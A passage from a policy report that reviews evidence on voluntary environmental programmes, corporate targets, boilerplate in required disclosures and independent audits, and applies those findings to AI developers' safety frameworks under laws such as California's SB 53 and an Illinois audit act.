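Expulsion is also a limited punishment, because competition law generally prevents an association from organizing a boycott of companies that ignore its rules, and an expelled company can carry on polluting. Expulsion can make a membership list more informative without making the industry cleaner. Without expulsion, though, Lenox expects the standard to decline. If following common practice protects a company in court, members can all do a little less each year and still be protected.

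Government sponsorship doesn't solve the problem of selection. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) used to run a programme called Performance Track and praised its members as top performers. Researchers who compared members with similar facilities report in The Regulatory Review's *Rethinking the Value of Voluntary Environmental Programs* that the members were no more responsible. The EPA could never show that members had done more to reduce their environmental impact, either.

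### ISO 14001

ISO 14001 is an international standard for environmental management and the most widely adopted voluntary environmental programme in the world. To be certified, a facility must write an environmental policy, set its own objectives, assign people to meet them, and review the results. An outside auditor checks that this system exists and that the facility uses it. The standard doesn't limit how much the facility may pollute.

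ISO 14001 is the closest environmental equivalent of an AI safety framework, because the company largely writes the rules that apply to it and the auditor checks whether it follows them, not whether they are adequate. If companies usually wrote themselves easy rules, certification should have had little effect on pollution.

Studies of American facilities suggest that ISO 14001 certification had an effect. *Covenants with Weak Swords* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) examined over 3,000 facilities that were major sources of air pollution and found that certified facilities reduced their emissions more than others did, even after controlling for their past emissions, legal records and decision to join. A companion study of nearly 3,700 facilities (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) found that certified facilities also complied better with clean-air law than they would have without joining.

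The "weak sword" in the title is the programme's limited power to monitor and punish. Certified facilities undergo audits but don't have to publish the results. The findings therefore give some support to the view that modest outside checking can make a self-written standard work.

Michael Toffel studied the same standard, ISO 14001, at thousands of manufacturing facilities. In *Resolving Information Asymmetries in Markets*, he reports that it attracted companies that were already cleaner than average, and that they improved further after adopting it. Both results are the opposite of King and Lenox's. Toffel suggests that independent verification explains the difference.

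Other evaluations of ISO 14001 have produced uneven results, so the standard doesn't reliably reduce pollution. Some of the success may also be due to a facility's managers, since those who pay for an audit probably already take pollution seriously. No statistical correction can fully separate their influence from that of the certificate.

### Whether outside checks explain the difference

Responsible Care later provided a good test of Toffel's explanation, because from 2005 it required members to obtain certification from outside auditors. The codes and most of the companies stayed the same, so if verification was what the programme had lacked, members should have started to improve faster than other chemical companies.

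Third-party certification doesn't seem to have reduced emissions or accidents. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no statistically discernible effect on emissions, on average. In *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic studied 1,136 facilities over the same period and found no significant effect on the probability or severity of accidents, though accidents are rare enough that they could have missed a small improvement.

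The audits may have failed because auditors can certify a company that has a procedure for reducing waste and follows it, however little waste the procedure removes. But ISO 14001 audits have the same limitation, so this can't be the whole explanation. Another possibility is that certification helps mainly when companies seek it out. Companies that volunteer for ISO 14001 may use the audit to find problems, while those that needed a certificate to stay in their trade association may have done the minimum to pass.

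Studies that pool many evaluations give some support to stricter programmes. *Assessing the Performance of Voluntary Environmental Programs* (Darnall and Sides, 2008) found that participants overall did no better than non-participants, and that programmes relying on self-monitoring did particularly badly. *When Are Voluntary Environmental Programs More Effective?* (Flankova, Tashman and colleagues, 2024) covers 103 studies of 23 programmes. Its main result is that the quality of a programme's governance, meaning the rigour of its internal rules and checks, determines whether participants improve their environmental performance. However, governance quality covers several mechanisms, so this doesn't prove that either audits or penalties would work on their own.

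Many of the underlying studies also have weak methods. *The Evidence Base for Environmental and Socioeconomic Impacts of “Sustainable” Certification* reviewed research on schemes that certify goods and services as environmentally friendly. Only 14 of the 37 relevant studies it identified used methods likely to give credible results, and six of those 14 found environmental or social benefits. A reader who counted only favourable studies, without checking how they chose their comparison groups, would get far too positive an impression.

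Andrew King looks back on this research in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* and says that effective programmes use pressure from campaigners or the threat of government regulation to discipline members. He says they also have clear and impartial evaluation, often by third parties, and forums for changing the rules. On this view, Responsible Care's certificates could have failed because an auditor's report has little effect unless someone is ready to act on it.

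### What regulators add

In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) directly tested the importance of regulators. The EPA reduces penalties for companies that find, report and correct their own violations of environmental law. Short and Toffel studied American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003 to learn when facilities that committed to this self-policing improved.

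Facilities were more likely to keep their commitment to police themselves if regulators closely watched them and their competitors. This suggests that inspections make self-policing work better and aren't just a substitute for it. Facilities with poor compliance records, which most needed to improve, were much less likely to keep their commitment.

More surprisingly, facilities were also more likely to follow through on commitments they had made without an explicit threat of punishment. A manager who promises to improve while facing a penalty may mainly want to avoid the penalty. Regular inspection put useful pressure on companies, but direct threats tended to produce promises they didn't keep.

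SB 53 has nearly the opposite balance, because it provides for fines but not routine inspections. If the result for clean air also holds for AI, California would gain more from inspecting developers regularly than from raising the maximum fine. The comparison isn't exact, because an air inspector can measure what comes out of a chimney and knows the legal limit.

### How to recognize an easy target

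Companies also set themselves numerical targets, such as a 30% cut in greenhouse gas emissions by a certain year. Such a target looks easy to check, but it can still be a weak commitment if the company would have met it anyway.

Suppose a company emitted 100,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2015 and has cut 3,000 tonnes every year since, reaching 85,000 tonnes in 2020. It now announces a target of 30% below its 2015 emissions by 2025. Researchers could test how ambitious this target is in several ways.

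| Test | Result for this company | Weakness of the test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How much has the company already achieved? | Half of the promised cut happened before the announcement | The company may have a good reason for the starting year |
| Where would the past trend lead? | To 70,000 tonnes, exactly the target | The cheapest cuts may be gone, so continuing the trend may be hard |
| What do competitors promise? | If they promise 20%, the target looks ambitious | All the companies may have easy targets |
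| What does an outside benchmark require? | A benchmark of 4.2% of 2015 emissions a year would require a cut of 42% | Someone has to agree on the benchmark |

The target does poorly on three of the tests but well on the comparison with competitors. A journalist who saw only the headline figure of 30% would have no reason to suspect a problem.

In 1991 the EPA launched the 33/50 programme, whose members pledged to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals by a third by 1992 and by half by 1995. The EPA measured these cuts from 1988, so companies could count three years of reductions that the programme couldn't have caused. Economists still disagree about how much of the later decline the programme caused.

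The choice of unit can also make results look better. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that members have cut their greenhouse gas intensity by 14% since 2017. Intensity means emissions per unit of output, so a company that cut its intensity by 14% while growing by 17% would emit slightly more than before. The council also says that nearly 1,200 facilities undergo outside audits. But it doesn't compare its members with other companies or with their own earlier trend, so readers can't tell from its figures what the programme achieved.

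### Whether companies keep ambitious targets

In *The Effect of Target Difficulty on Target Completion*, Ioannou, Li and Serafeim (2016) found that companies with more difficult carbon emissions targets completed a higher percentage of them. They used data that companies had reported to CDP, a non-profit that collects environmental information, and counted a larger promised cut in emissions as a more difficult target. If companies set targets mainly to avoid failing, they should instead complete the easy ones most often.

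This is some of the best evidence against the idea that self-set targets are usually just for show. Difficult targets may make companies try harder by justifying investments, such as a new boiler or a redesigned factory, that a small target wouldn't. Alternatively, the companies that promise deep cuts may be those that already know how to make them. If difficulty motivates companies, a regulator could improve results by pushing for harder targets, but if more capable companies simply choose harder targets, pushing the others to copy them would produce more failures.

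The size of a promised cut is also an imperfect measure of difficulty. A power company about to close its last coal plant can promise a large reduction with little risk of missing it. These companies also faced no fine for missing their targets, so the study can't show what targets they would have chosen if failure had been expensive.

In *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (*Nature Climate Change*, 2025), Jiang, Kim and Lu examined what happened to the emissions targets that 1,041 companies had set for 2020. They found that 633 companies met their targets, 88 missed them and 320 stopped reporting on them.

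The success rate is therefore 88% among companies that reported a result, but 61% among all the companies that made a promise. Companies that expected to fail had a reason not to report, though some that didn't report may have replaced an old target with a better one. The higher figure would overstate the companies' success even if every report were accurate. The pandemic also reduced travel and industrial activity in 2020, and some companies may have met their targets only because of that.

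The companies faced few consequences for failing. The media covered only three of the 88 failures, and Jiang and colleagues found no significant reaction from investors. Yet announcing the targets had brought companies more favourable coverage and better environmental ratings. A company in this position can announce an ambitious target, receive the praise, and stop mentioning the target if it falls short, so it doesn't need to weaken its promise.

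This problem differs from the one in the earlier model, where a penalty makes companies cautious about promising. When nobody follows up, companies have a reason to promise too much. Introducing a penalty might then make the average promise both lower and more honest, and an observer who looked only at the targets would mistake an improvement for a decline. The platforms' cuts to the EU's disinformation code may be an example.

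### When missing a target costs money

Some companies attach a penalty to their own targets by issuing sustainability-linked bonds, on which they pay investors a higher interest rate if they miss a target. The company proposes the target, although investors can refuse to buy the bond. Because missing the target costs the company money, it has a direct incentive to choose an easy one.

The penalties are usually modest. A common one is an extra 0.25 percentage points of interest, which on a $500 million bond comes to $1.25 million a year. If the bond lasts seven years and performance is checked after five, the company pays the penalty for at most two years, or $2.5 million in total. Suppose investors who like the target accept an interest rate 0.1 percentage points lower from the start. The company saves $3.5 million over the seven years, so it comes out $1 million ahead even if it misses the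 target.

Kölbel and Lambillon (2022), in *Who Pays for Sustainability?*, found that companies issuing sustainability-linked bonds borrowed more cheaply on average, and that the saving was often larger than the maximum penalty for missing their targets. Ul Haq and Doumbia (2022), in *Structural Loopholes in Sustainability-Linked Bonds*, identified two features that can shrink the penalty. A company can set a late date for the target, which leaves fewer years of higher interest, or reserve the right to repay the bond early.

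In 2022, Bloomberg News examined the targets in more than 100 bonds worth almost €70 billion and judged most targets weak, irrelevant or already achieved. The already achieved targets are the clearest case, because a target that a company has met before it sells the bond can't motivate it to do anything. Judging whether a target is weak or irrelevant requires more interpretation.

Banks also make sustainability-linked loans, in which the interest rate can usually rise or fall. These are harder to study because borrowers often keep the targets private, so outsiders can't apply any of the tests in the table to them. The bank may also care more about keeping a good customer than about the target.

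Some companies have nevertheless accepted targets they could miss. The Italian energy company Enel promised bondholders that by 2023 it would emit no more than 148 grams of greenhouse gases for each kilowatt-hour of electricity it generated. It emitted 160 grams and had to pay a higher interest rate on several bonds. If investors counted only missed targets, Enel, like Developer A in the first section, would rank below a company that had promised something it had already done.

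Weak bond targets are consistent with the theory that companies weaken targets strategically, but they don't prove it. Companies may choose this kind of bond because they already expect to do well, and some may set equally weak targets when no money is at stake. A better test would compare the targets in each company's bond and sustainability report. If companies regularly promised more in the report, where missing a target carries no financial penalty, the bond's penalty would be the most likely reason. OpenAI's two frameworks partly fit this pattern, since the voluntary one requires more specific safeguards.

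### Applying the findings to AI developers

Researchers can't repeat most of these studies for AI. King and Lenox studied 3,606 facilities, while SaferAI could find only 12 company frameworks to score in 2025. With so few companies, one unusual developer can change the average, and it is hard to find a non-member that otherwise resembles a member. SB 53 at least removes the choice of whether to join for large developers.

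AI also has no agreed measure of harm. The law specified which releases chemical companies had to report, and King and Lenox could use government thresholds to compare arsenic roughly with alcohol. There is no accepted way to compare a model that gives dangerous advice about viruses with one that escapes from a test environment. A developer that monitors its models closely will also find more incidents, so counting incidents can make it look worse than a less careful developer. King and Lenox had a milder version of this problem when they considered whether members looked dirty because they reported carefully.

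King and Lenox left accidents out of their analysis because there were too few to reveal much about a company's performance. The worst AI harms would also be rare. Suppose ten AI developers each have a 2% chance of a severe incident every year, and a new programme is supposed to halve that. If the programme has no effect, we should expect about two incidents in the next ten years. But there is still a 40% chance of one or none, which supporters could easily mistake for success.

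Some of the tests for easy targets work without data on thousands of companies or a measure of harm. For example, an auditor can check whether a developer already met a new promise on the day of publication. If so, the promise adds little, however precise it is. The auditor needs to know the developer's past practice to check this, which is a good reason to ask developers to publish it alongside their promises.

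Outsiders could also list every AI safety promise with a deadline and record whether the company met it, missed it or stopped mentioning it. Anthropic's roadmap of public safety goals would be a good place to start. The total should include promises that disappear, as it did in Jiang and colleagues' study.

Nuclear power is a closer precedent than chemicals for an industry with few companies and rare disasters. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, American nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants. King and Lenox cite Joseph Rees's judgement that the institute greatly reduced the risk of accidents. It could turn to the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The institute twice passed its own assessments to the commission, which ordered a shutdown in one case.

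Regulation had left the nuclear operators with little competition, so a plant that closed for repairs didn't lose customers to a less careful rival. AI developers do face that risk, and Anthropic gave it as the main reason for dropping its promise to pause. An institute that inspected AI developers would therefore need a regulator able to impose the same delay on the competitors of any developer that paused. Otherwise, the institute's members would have a strong reason to keep its standards low.

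## Studies of boilerplate in required disclosures

SB 53 makes developers write about ten subjects but lets them decide most of what they say. American and British company law has worked this way for decades, requiring companies to warn investors about risks, explain departures from a code on how to run a board, and report on slavery in their supply chains. Much of what companies write is boilerplate, standard text that would fit almost any company, so readers learn nothing from it about the company that wrote it. But American companies' risk warnings still give investors some information, especially when they include names and numbers.

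### How researchers measure boilerplate

Nobody can read tens of thousands of annual reports, so researchers use software to look for signs of boilerplate. Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence (2017), in *The evolution of 10-K textual disclosure*, studied 10-Ks, the annual reports that American public companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Their measures included:

- Boilerplate: the share of words in sentences that contain a four-word phrase used by at least 75% of companies that year.
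- Stickiness: the share of words in sentences that contain an eight-word phrase from the same company's previous report.
- Specificity: the number of people, places, organizations, sums of money, percentages, dates and times mentioned per 1,000 words.

Suppose a company that makes electric buses is choosing between two warnings:

- General: "We depend on a limited number of suppliers, and any disruption could adversely affect our business."
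- Specific: "We buy 80% of our batteries from Dorran Cells in Busan under a supply contract that expires in June 2027."

Suppose more than 75% of companies use the phrase "adversely affect our business". A year later, the bus company buys 60% of its batteries from Dorran and has extended the contract to 2030. It would change only those two numbers in the specific warning and leave the general warning as it was.

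| Measure | General warning | Specific warning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Boilerplate | 100% | 0% |
| Stickiness, a year later | 100% | 100% |
| Specificity | 0 per 1,000 words | 200 per 1,000 words (4 in 20) |

The specific warning scores far better on two measures, but the third doesn't register an important update. The new sentence counts as sticky because it still contains the words "of our batteries from Dorran Cells in Busan". Specificity can mislead too, since a company could raise its score by mentioning when its headquarters opened. None of the measures depends on whether a statement is true.

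### Risk warnings in American annual reports

Dyer and colleagues examined 75,991 reports by 10,452 companies from 1996 to 2013. The median report grew from about 23,000 words to almost 50,000. The amount of boilerplate and sticky text tripled, so its share of the report rose. Specificity fell. Changes in the companies, such as their size, debts and losses, didn't explain these trends.

The researchers then used software to sort the text into 150 topics. Three topics, each the subject of a new rule, accounted for virtually all the growth: risk factors, internal controls (the checks that prevent errors and fraud in a company's accounts) and the valuation of assets. The table gives the medians for two of them.

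| Subject | Boilerplate | Stickiness | Specificity per 1,000 words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risk factors | 29% | 86% | 14 |
| Internal controls | 87% | 90% | 26 |
| Everything except compliance with reporting rules | 23% | 65% | 54 |

Risk factors contain only slightly more boilerplate than ordinary business text, but they are much vaguer and companies change them less. Companies can therefore be vague in their own words, so a search for copied phrases would miss a lot of uninformative text.

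The SEC has required a section on risk factors since 2005. Companies with volatile share prices had often written about their risks before then, and the rule changed their disclosures relatively little. Companies with the least volatile shares added a lot of text, which was more repetitive and less specific than what the riskier companies wrote. Some boilerplate therefore comes from companies that must disclose risks but have little to report. The largest AI developers can't easily use this excuse, because SB 53's main duties apply only to companies whose models are powerful enough to raise the risks in question.

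The rules probably caused much of the growth. Dyer and colleagues also looked at 16,038 annual reports from companies outside the United States, which the SEC's rules on risk factors and internal controls didn't cover, and found almost no text on either subject. But they didn't test whether the American reports became less useful. Miller (2017), in *Discussion of "The Evolution of 10-K Textual Disclosure"*, advises caution about drawing strong conclusions from any single finding in the study.

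### What investors learn from the warnings

Campbell, Chen and colleagues (2013), in *The information content of mandatory risk factor disclosures in corporate filings*, found that companies facing greater risk disclosed more risk factors, and wrote more about the kinds of risk they faced. The disclosures therefore weren't pure boilerplate, which wouldn't vary with a company's actual risks.

Hope, Hu and Lu (2016), in *The benefits of specific risk-factor disclosures*, tested whether specific warnings were more useful than general ones. They used software much like Dyer and colleagues' to measure specificity in 14,865 annual reports, after checking that its scores closely matched those of accounting students who read a sample. Then they measured how far each company's share price moved, up or down, in the three days around publication.

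Share prices moved slightly more when the risk factors were more specific. An increase of one standard deviation in specificity added 0.08 percentage points to an average move of about 4%. Sums of money and dates seemed to matter most. To check that companies with more specific risk factors didn't simply have more volatile share prices, Hope and colleagues compared each company's 2006 specificity score with its price movements from 2001 to 2004, before the rule existed, and found no connection.

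Specific warnings also seemed to help professional analysts. Analysts at Morgan Stanley forecast a likely share price for the following year, along with an optimistic and a pessimistic price. A wide gap between the optimistic and pessimistic prices should mean that the share price is hard to predict. In a sample of 627 forecasts, the gap reliably indicated how wrong the likely price would be only for companies that described their risks in specific terms.

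These results are compatible with the growth of boilerplate. Dyer and colleagues show that the typical report became vaguer, while the other two studies show that differences between companies are still informative. A reader who compares several companies can learn from text that looks useless in any one report.

Changes to disclosures over time are also informative, though readers may overlook them. ThinkAdvisor's *Why You Should Read Those Boring 10-K Filings* (2018) describes research finding that changes to the text of annual reports had little immediate effect on share prices but strongly predicted later movements. If the same is true of AI safety frameworks, a new version with every edit marked would be more useful to most readers than a clean one.

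Hope and colleagues found that specificity made a difference only among companies that spent relatively little on research. They took low research spending as a sign that a company had few secrets to protect. Companies that spent more wrote less specifically. AI developers spend heavily on research, so some of their vagueness may be meant to keep information from competitors rather than regulators.

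### Why a vague warning can be safer in court

American law gives companies a reason to make their warnings specific. Under a 1995 statute, investors who sue over a failed forecast can lose at an early stage if the forecast came with "meaningful cautionary statements". According to a report that accompanied the statute, boilerplate isn't enough. The bus company could therefore lose this protection if it relied on the general warning and a judge found that warning too vague.

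A general warning about suppliers covers a shortage of computer chips that stops production, but a specific warning about batteries doesn't. If a company gave only the battery warning, investors could argue that it had failed to mention an important risk. In the judicial opinions studied in *Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate?* (2018), this kind of omission was the most common reason for finding a company's warnings inadequate.

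The same study examined 144 lawsuits to see which danger was greater. Judges were less likely to reject warnings that were long or vague. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of vagueness reduced the probability of rejection by about 14%, and the same increase in length reduced it by about 8%. One judge defended Motorola's risk factors partly by noting that they were more than eight pages long.

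The researchers warn that vagueness may not have caused the better results, because the judges may have noticed other strengths in the vague warnings. The sample also includes only companies that investors sued. Still, companies and their lawyers could reasonably conclude from such rulings that specific warnings are dangerous, whatever Congress intended.

Fear of lawsuits doesn't always make disclosure worse. In *Carrot or Stick?*, Nelson and Pritchard (2014) studied risk-factor disclosures before and after the SEC made them compulsory. While disclosure was voluntary and legal protection was the main reason for it, companies at greater risk of being sued disclosed more risks, updated the wording more often and wrote more readably than others. These differences shrank after the rule.

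Companies also have more reason to add warnings than promises, because another warning can protect them, whereas each new promise is something they might break. A legally cautious AI developer is therefore likely to write long, vague risk factors but make only a few vague promises in its safety framework.

### Copying without any intent to deceive

Suppose a lawyer at the bus company has to write about cyberattacks, and a competitor's paragraph on the subject has already survived a lawsuit. A new paragraph may be clearer, but it may also leave out something a court considers essential. The lawyer can copy the competitor's paragraph in good faith, because it's true of both companies and a judge has accepted it.

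Courts encourage boilerplate by following precedent. In one case, a judge accepted a company's warnings because they were "virtually identical" to language that a higher court had approved. Auditors also help the wording spread. A director at one of the four largest accounting firms told the researchers that the firm keeps a database of risk factors for clients to consult. The firm also records the SEC's criticisms so it can estimate how likely the agency is to criticize a client's text.

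The SEC's reviews may also reward copying. Its staff send a comment letter when they think a disclosure is deficient. Among 33,725 annual reports, those whose risk factors resembled others in the same industry were less likely to get a letter about those risk factors. The difference was only about 0.5% between the 25th and 75th percentiles for similarity, but borrowing a paragraph takes very little effort. Wording common across the whole economy gave no such advantage. The SEC's reviewers specialize by industry, so they may notice text that looks unusual for that industry.

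A whole industry could end up with the same text by these routes even if every company is honest, so copying isn't good evidence of strategic weakening. AI developers have so far had no court-approved wording to copy. If a judge ever accepts one developer's definition of "appropriate" testing, other companies will probably add it to their frameworks.

### "Comply or explain" in Britain

British listed companies may depart from their corporate governance code if they explain why. This is meant to let a company with unusual circumstances do something sensible and let shareholders judge its reasons. Unlike an AI developer choosing what to put in its framework, the company starts from a standard someone else wrote, so any departure should be easy to see.

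Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud (2010), in *Corporate governance in the UK*, studied 245 large non-financial companies from 1998 to 2004. They found that more companies complied over time, but that those that didn't often gave standard explanations. An earlier version, *Corporate Governance in the UK* (Faure-Grimaud, Arcot and Bruno, 2005), reports that average compliance with eight provisions rose from 77% to 91%. It also reports that companies gave no explanation for 17% of their departures from a provision, although the code required one.

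Most of the explanations that companies did give were general. The pest-control company Rentokil Initial justified long contracts for its directors by saying that they were "in the best interests of the company", which could defend almost any decision. The drug company GlaxoSmithKline also had long contracts, but explained that they helped to protect its intellectual property by restricting directors who left to work for competitors. Faure-Grimaud and colleagues estimated that only about two in ten departures from the governance code came with a specific explanation like this. They didn't judge whether the specific reasons were good, so the share with good reasons may be lower.

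Companies that gave a poor explanation usually repeated it each year until they complied. Shareholders seemed to care whether a company complied but not how well it explained itself. The supermarket chain Morrisons broke six of the eight provisions and had no outside directors on its board. This apparently caused it little trouble while profits were good, and investors forced changes only after a series of profit warnings in 2004 and 2005.

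They may have missed useful information. Shares in companies that complied or gave specific reasons returned about 5% a year more than shares in companies with poor explanations or none. The gap was larger after the researchers adjusted for company size and valuation. But they didn't account for all the other differences that affect returns, and six years is a short period for such a comparison.

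In 2015, the head of Britain's governance regulator defended the "comply or explain" system, arguing that flexibility had allowed the code to set more demanding standards than hard rules could (Hinks, 2015, *More scrutiny on the way for 'comply or explain'*). In 2014, 94% of companies complied with all of the code's provisions or all but one or two. This is a real achievement for a code that companies may legally ignore, but the figure doesn't measure the quality of explanations, which the regulator was also planning to examine.

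SB 53 requires developers to justify material changes to their frameworks, much like the "explain" half of Britain's "comply or explain" approach. The British experience suggests that many developers will write little more than that the change was in everyone's interests, unless someone with influence over the company objects.

Faure-Grimaud and colleagues also suggest a way to choose which provisions to make compulsory. They compared how often companies gave specific reasons for departing from each provision with how often they gave none. Hardly any companies gave a specific reason for having too few outside directors, so making that provision compulsory would do little harm. Many gave specific reasons for not naming a senior independent director, so flexibility was more valuable there.

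### Modern slavery statements

The UK's Modern Slavery Act 2015 requires companies with annual turnover above £36 million to publish a statement each year about slavery and human trafficking. A company can comply by reporting that it has taken no steps to prevent them. An honest statement of inaction looks worse than several paragraphs about the company's values, even though it is clearer and easier to check.

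The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights published *Forced Labour in UK Supply Chains* in July 2025. According to Linklaters' *Joint Committee on Human Rights publishes report on forced labour*, the committee concluded that few companies complied properly with the reporting duty and that the duty wasn't effective in preventing forced labour. It blamed the fact that companies could report that they had taken no action and didn't have to provide evidence for their claims. Ropes & Gray's *UK Parliament Committee Recommends Significant Expansion of Corporate Forced Labor* reports that the committee wanted to abolish the option to report no action, penalize companies that failed to report, and make companies investigate their supply chains.

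The committee's verdict is less precise than the studies of annual reports because it doesn't show what share of the statements were boilerplate. It also doesn't show whether companies with specific statements did more to prevent forced labour, and a company could write an excellent statement and still buy from a factory that abuses its workers.

The government has since accepted that reporting isn't enough. In *Responsible Business Conduct*, Reynolds told Parliament in November 2026 that a review had found the existing approach "overly reliant on voluntary action and reporting measures". The government plans to make companies with turnover above £350 million identify, assess and address human rights abuses in their operations and supply chains. It also plans to strengthen the Modern Slavery Act through a separate bill.

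The new duty would reach far fewer companies, because its threshold is almost ten times that of the reporting requirement. It would still leave room for judgement about what counts as addressing a risk. But a covered company could no longer comply with the law just by reporting that it had done nothing.

### When required disclosures stay informative

Standard formats help when they require facts that readers can compare. Dyer and colleagues cite research showing that American companies published more figures after the SEC introduced a machine-readable format. Fixed wording can also help by making unusual statements stand out. Most text about internal controls is boilerplate, but companies with serious weaknesses in their controls write more. A standard format for AI frameworks would be much more useful if, instead of only supplying headings, it asked for the name of each test, the result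 that would delay a release, and the date of the last change.

Disclosure requirements also work better when companies can skip what doesn't apply to them. Companies had more freedom to do this for asset valuations, and those with many hard-to-value assets added more than twice as much text as those with few, apparently because they had more to report.

Readers with money at stake give companies another reason to be informative. Investors and analysts can use a specific risk factor to decide what a share is worth, while few customers will read a modern slavery statement before buying a shirt. But Morrisons' shareholders also had money at stake, and they largely ignored its explanations until the company was in trouble. Having money at stake helps only if readers see a connection between the text and what they could lose.

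Regulators can also ask companies to revise weak disclosures. The SEC told one building-materials company that its warning about pension investments was "too broad and generic" and asked why the risk was unique to the company. In a random sample of 200 comment letters about risk factors, a lack of specificity was the most common complaint. But the letters haven't solved the problem. Hope and colleagues found that companies added specific details from 2006 to 2011 but added other words even faster.

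The SEC has to review thousands of companies, each at least once every three years. If its staff mostly notice text that differs from the industry norm, a company can avoid attention by being as vague as its competitors. There are few enough large AI developers that a reviewer could read every safety framework in full, and wouldn't need to rely on spotting differences from the norm.

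## Evidence on adding standards the company did not write

A reviewer who read every AI safety framework could ask for clearer promises, but could compare them only with other companies' promises. A government can add another point of comparison by writing part of the standard itself. Nobody has tested how AI developers would respond to this, so most of the evidence comes from factories and aircraft.

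### Options from light to heavy

The table lists seven options, roughly from the lightest to the heaviest. The last column returns to Developer B, which promised only "appropriate" testing.

| Option | What the company must do | What Developer B could still do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| List of changes | Publish every change to its framework, with the old and new wording | Keep its vague promise, since it has nothing to change |
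| Required subjects and formats | Name each test and the result that would delay a release | Name a few easy tests |
| Ban on rolling back | Keep its protections as strong as they were on a set date | Keep its vague promise for ever |
| Compliance audit | Let an outsider check whether it kept its promises | Pass |
| Adequacy audit | Let an outsider judge whether its promises, if kept, make the risk acceptably low | Look for a lenient auditor |
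| Minimum outcome | Achieve a result that the government sets, such as safeguards that withstand a certain amount of expert attack | Prepare for the official test and neglect other risks |
| Licence | Get permission before training or releasing a model | Hide bad results from the regulator |

Listing changes to its promises would take a company almost no effort and would address the silent revisions that Zhu found. It would make weakening a promise more embarrassing, but companies could still promise little from the start. They might make fewer bold promises if they knew they would have to publicly withdraw the ones they failed to keep.

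A required format shows how little a vague promise commits a company to. If B has to name its tests and names three, anyone can compare them with a rival's thirty. A ban on weakening existing promises, like the one British campaigners proposed for online platforms, protects strong promises but doesn't require B to promise more.

An adequacy audit is the lightest option that directly penalizes a company for promising too little. Under a minimum outcome, a company that misses the required result is in breach whatever it wrote in its framework. A licence also shifts the burden of proof to the company, which has to show that its model is safe enough and loses sales until it can. B would then want to promise whatever satisfied the regulator, but it would also have a much stronger reason to conceal a failed test.

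### Why a compliance audit isn't enough

The earlier model shows what a compliance audit might do by itself. When the penalty was $8 million and the state detected half of all breaches, the developer made ten promises, each costing it $60,000 a year in internal checks and $40,000 in expected penalties.

If annual audits raise the chance of detection to 90%, expected penalties rise to $72,000 per promise, so each promise now costs the developer $132,000. The eighth promise is worth only $125,000, so the developer stops at seven.

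Suppose the auditor also judges whether the framework is adequate, and thinks a safe developer needs to run thirty of these tests. For each one missing from the framework, the developer loses an average of $100,000 in delays and lost customers. The thirtieth promise is worth about $33,000 by itself and avoids a $100,000 loss, which together slightly exceed its $132,000 cost, so the developer makes all thirty promises.

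| | No audit | Compliance audit | Compliance and adequacy audit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cost of each promise | $100,000 | $132,000 | $132,000 |
| Cost of leaving out a needed test | None | None | $100,000 |
| Number of promises | 10 | 7 | 30 |
| Share of promises kept | 99% | 99% | 99% |

The numbers are invented, and a compliance audit could have the opposite effect if customers valued audited promises much more than unaudited ones. Compliance audits are also useful in themselves. Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that California has no systematic way to verify compliance with SB 53 and must rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. But the developer with seven promises and the one with thirty have the same compliance rate, so a compliance audit can't tell them apart.

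### What Illinois's auditors must judge

Starting in January 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* will require every large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor once a year. The law firm Latham & Watkins calls this the Act's most significant departure from the laws in California and New York, which only require developers to describe how they use outside assessors.

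The auditor must report whether the company "has substantially complied" with the Act's rules on frameworks, which include the duty to follow its own framework. The report must describe and explain any material deviations and recommend better ways to ensure compliance. It must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible have enough power to do their jobs.

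The Act doesn't require the auditor to judge whether the framework is adequate. The closest provision is the list of subjects a framework must cover, which is almost identical to California's and includes how the company reviews the "adequacy of mitigations". An auditor can therefore check that the company carried out the review it described, but doesn't have to say whether the conclusion was right. Developer A's auditor would probably report the missing test, while Developer B's would probably find that B had complied.

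The Act partly protects the auditor's independence. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the company can't make payment depend on the results. The auditor must see unredacted documents, and the company must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. But the company chooses and pays the auditor, who may hope to be hired again next year.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that auditors' independence matters a lot. Factories there hired their own environmental auditors, who often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above it. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) tested a system in which some factories were randomly assigned auditors, a central fund paid those auditors, and other inspectors sometimes checked their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report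 falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

Illinois could assign auditors randomly and pay them centrally without changing anything else in its audits. Copying the whole experiment would be harder, because Gujarat's auditors compared each factory's pollution with a legal limit, while an honest auditor in Illinois will have only the company's own framework to use as a standard.

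According to DLA Piper (2026), a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would have the federal government license and oversee the organizations that audit large developers. Licensing could exclude auditors who are incompetent or have conflicts of interest, but it wouldn't by itself determine whether auditors judged a developer's compliance with its own rules or the adequacy of those rules.

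### Rules that make companies write plans

SB 53 is an example of what Coglianese and Lazer (2003) call "management-based regulation." They describe three stages at which a government can intervene, by making a company plan how to control a risk, telling it which methods to use, or setting the result it must achieve. Food safety rules often take the planning approach, requiring a processor to work out where contamination could enter its production line and how to prevent it.

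Coglianese and Lazer argue that planning rules work best when companies differ too much for any single method to suit them all and the results are hard for the government to measure. If the companies are alike, the government can specify a good method. If it can measure results easily, it can set a target and let companies decide how to reach it.

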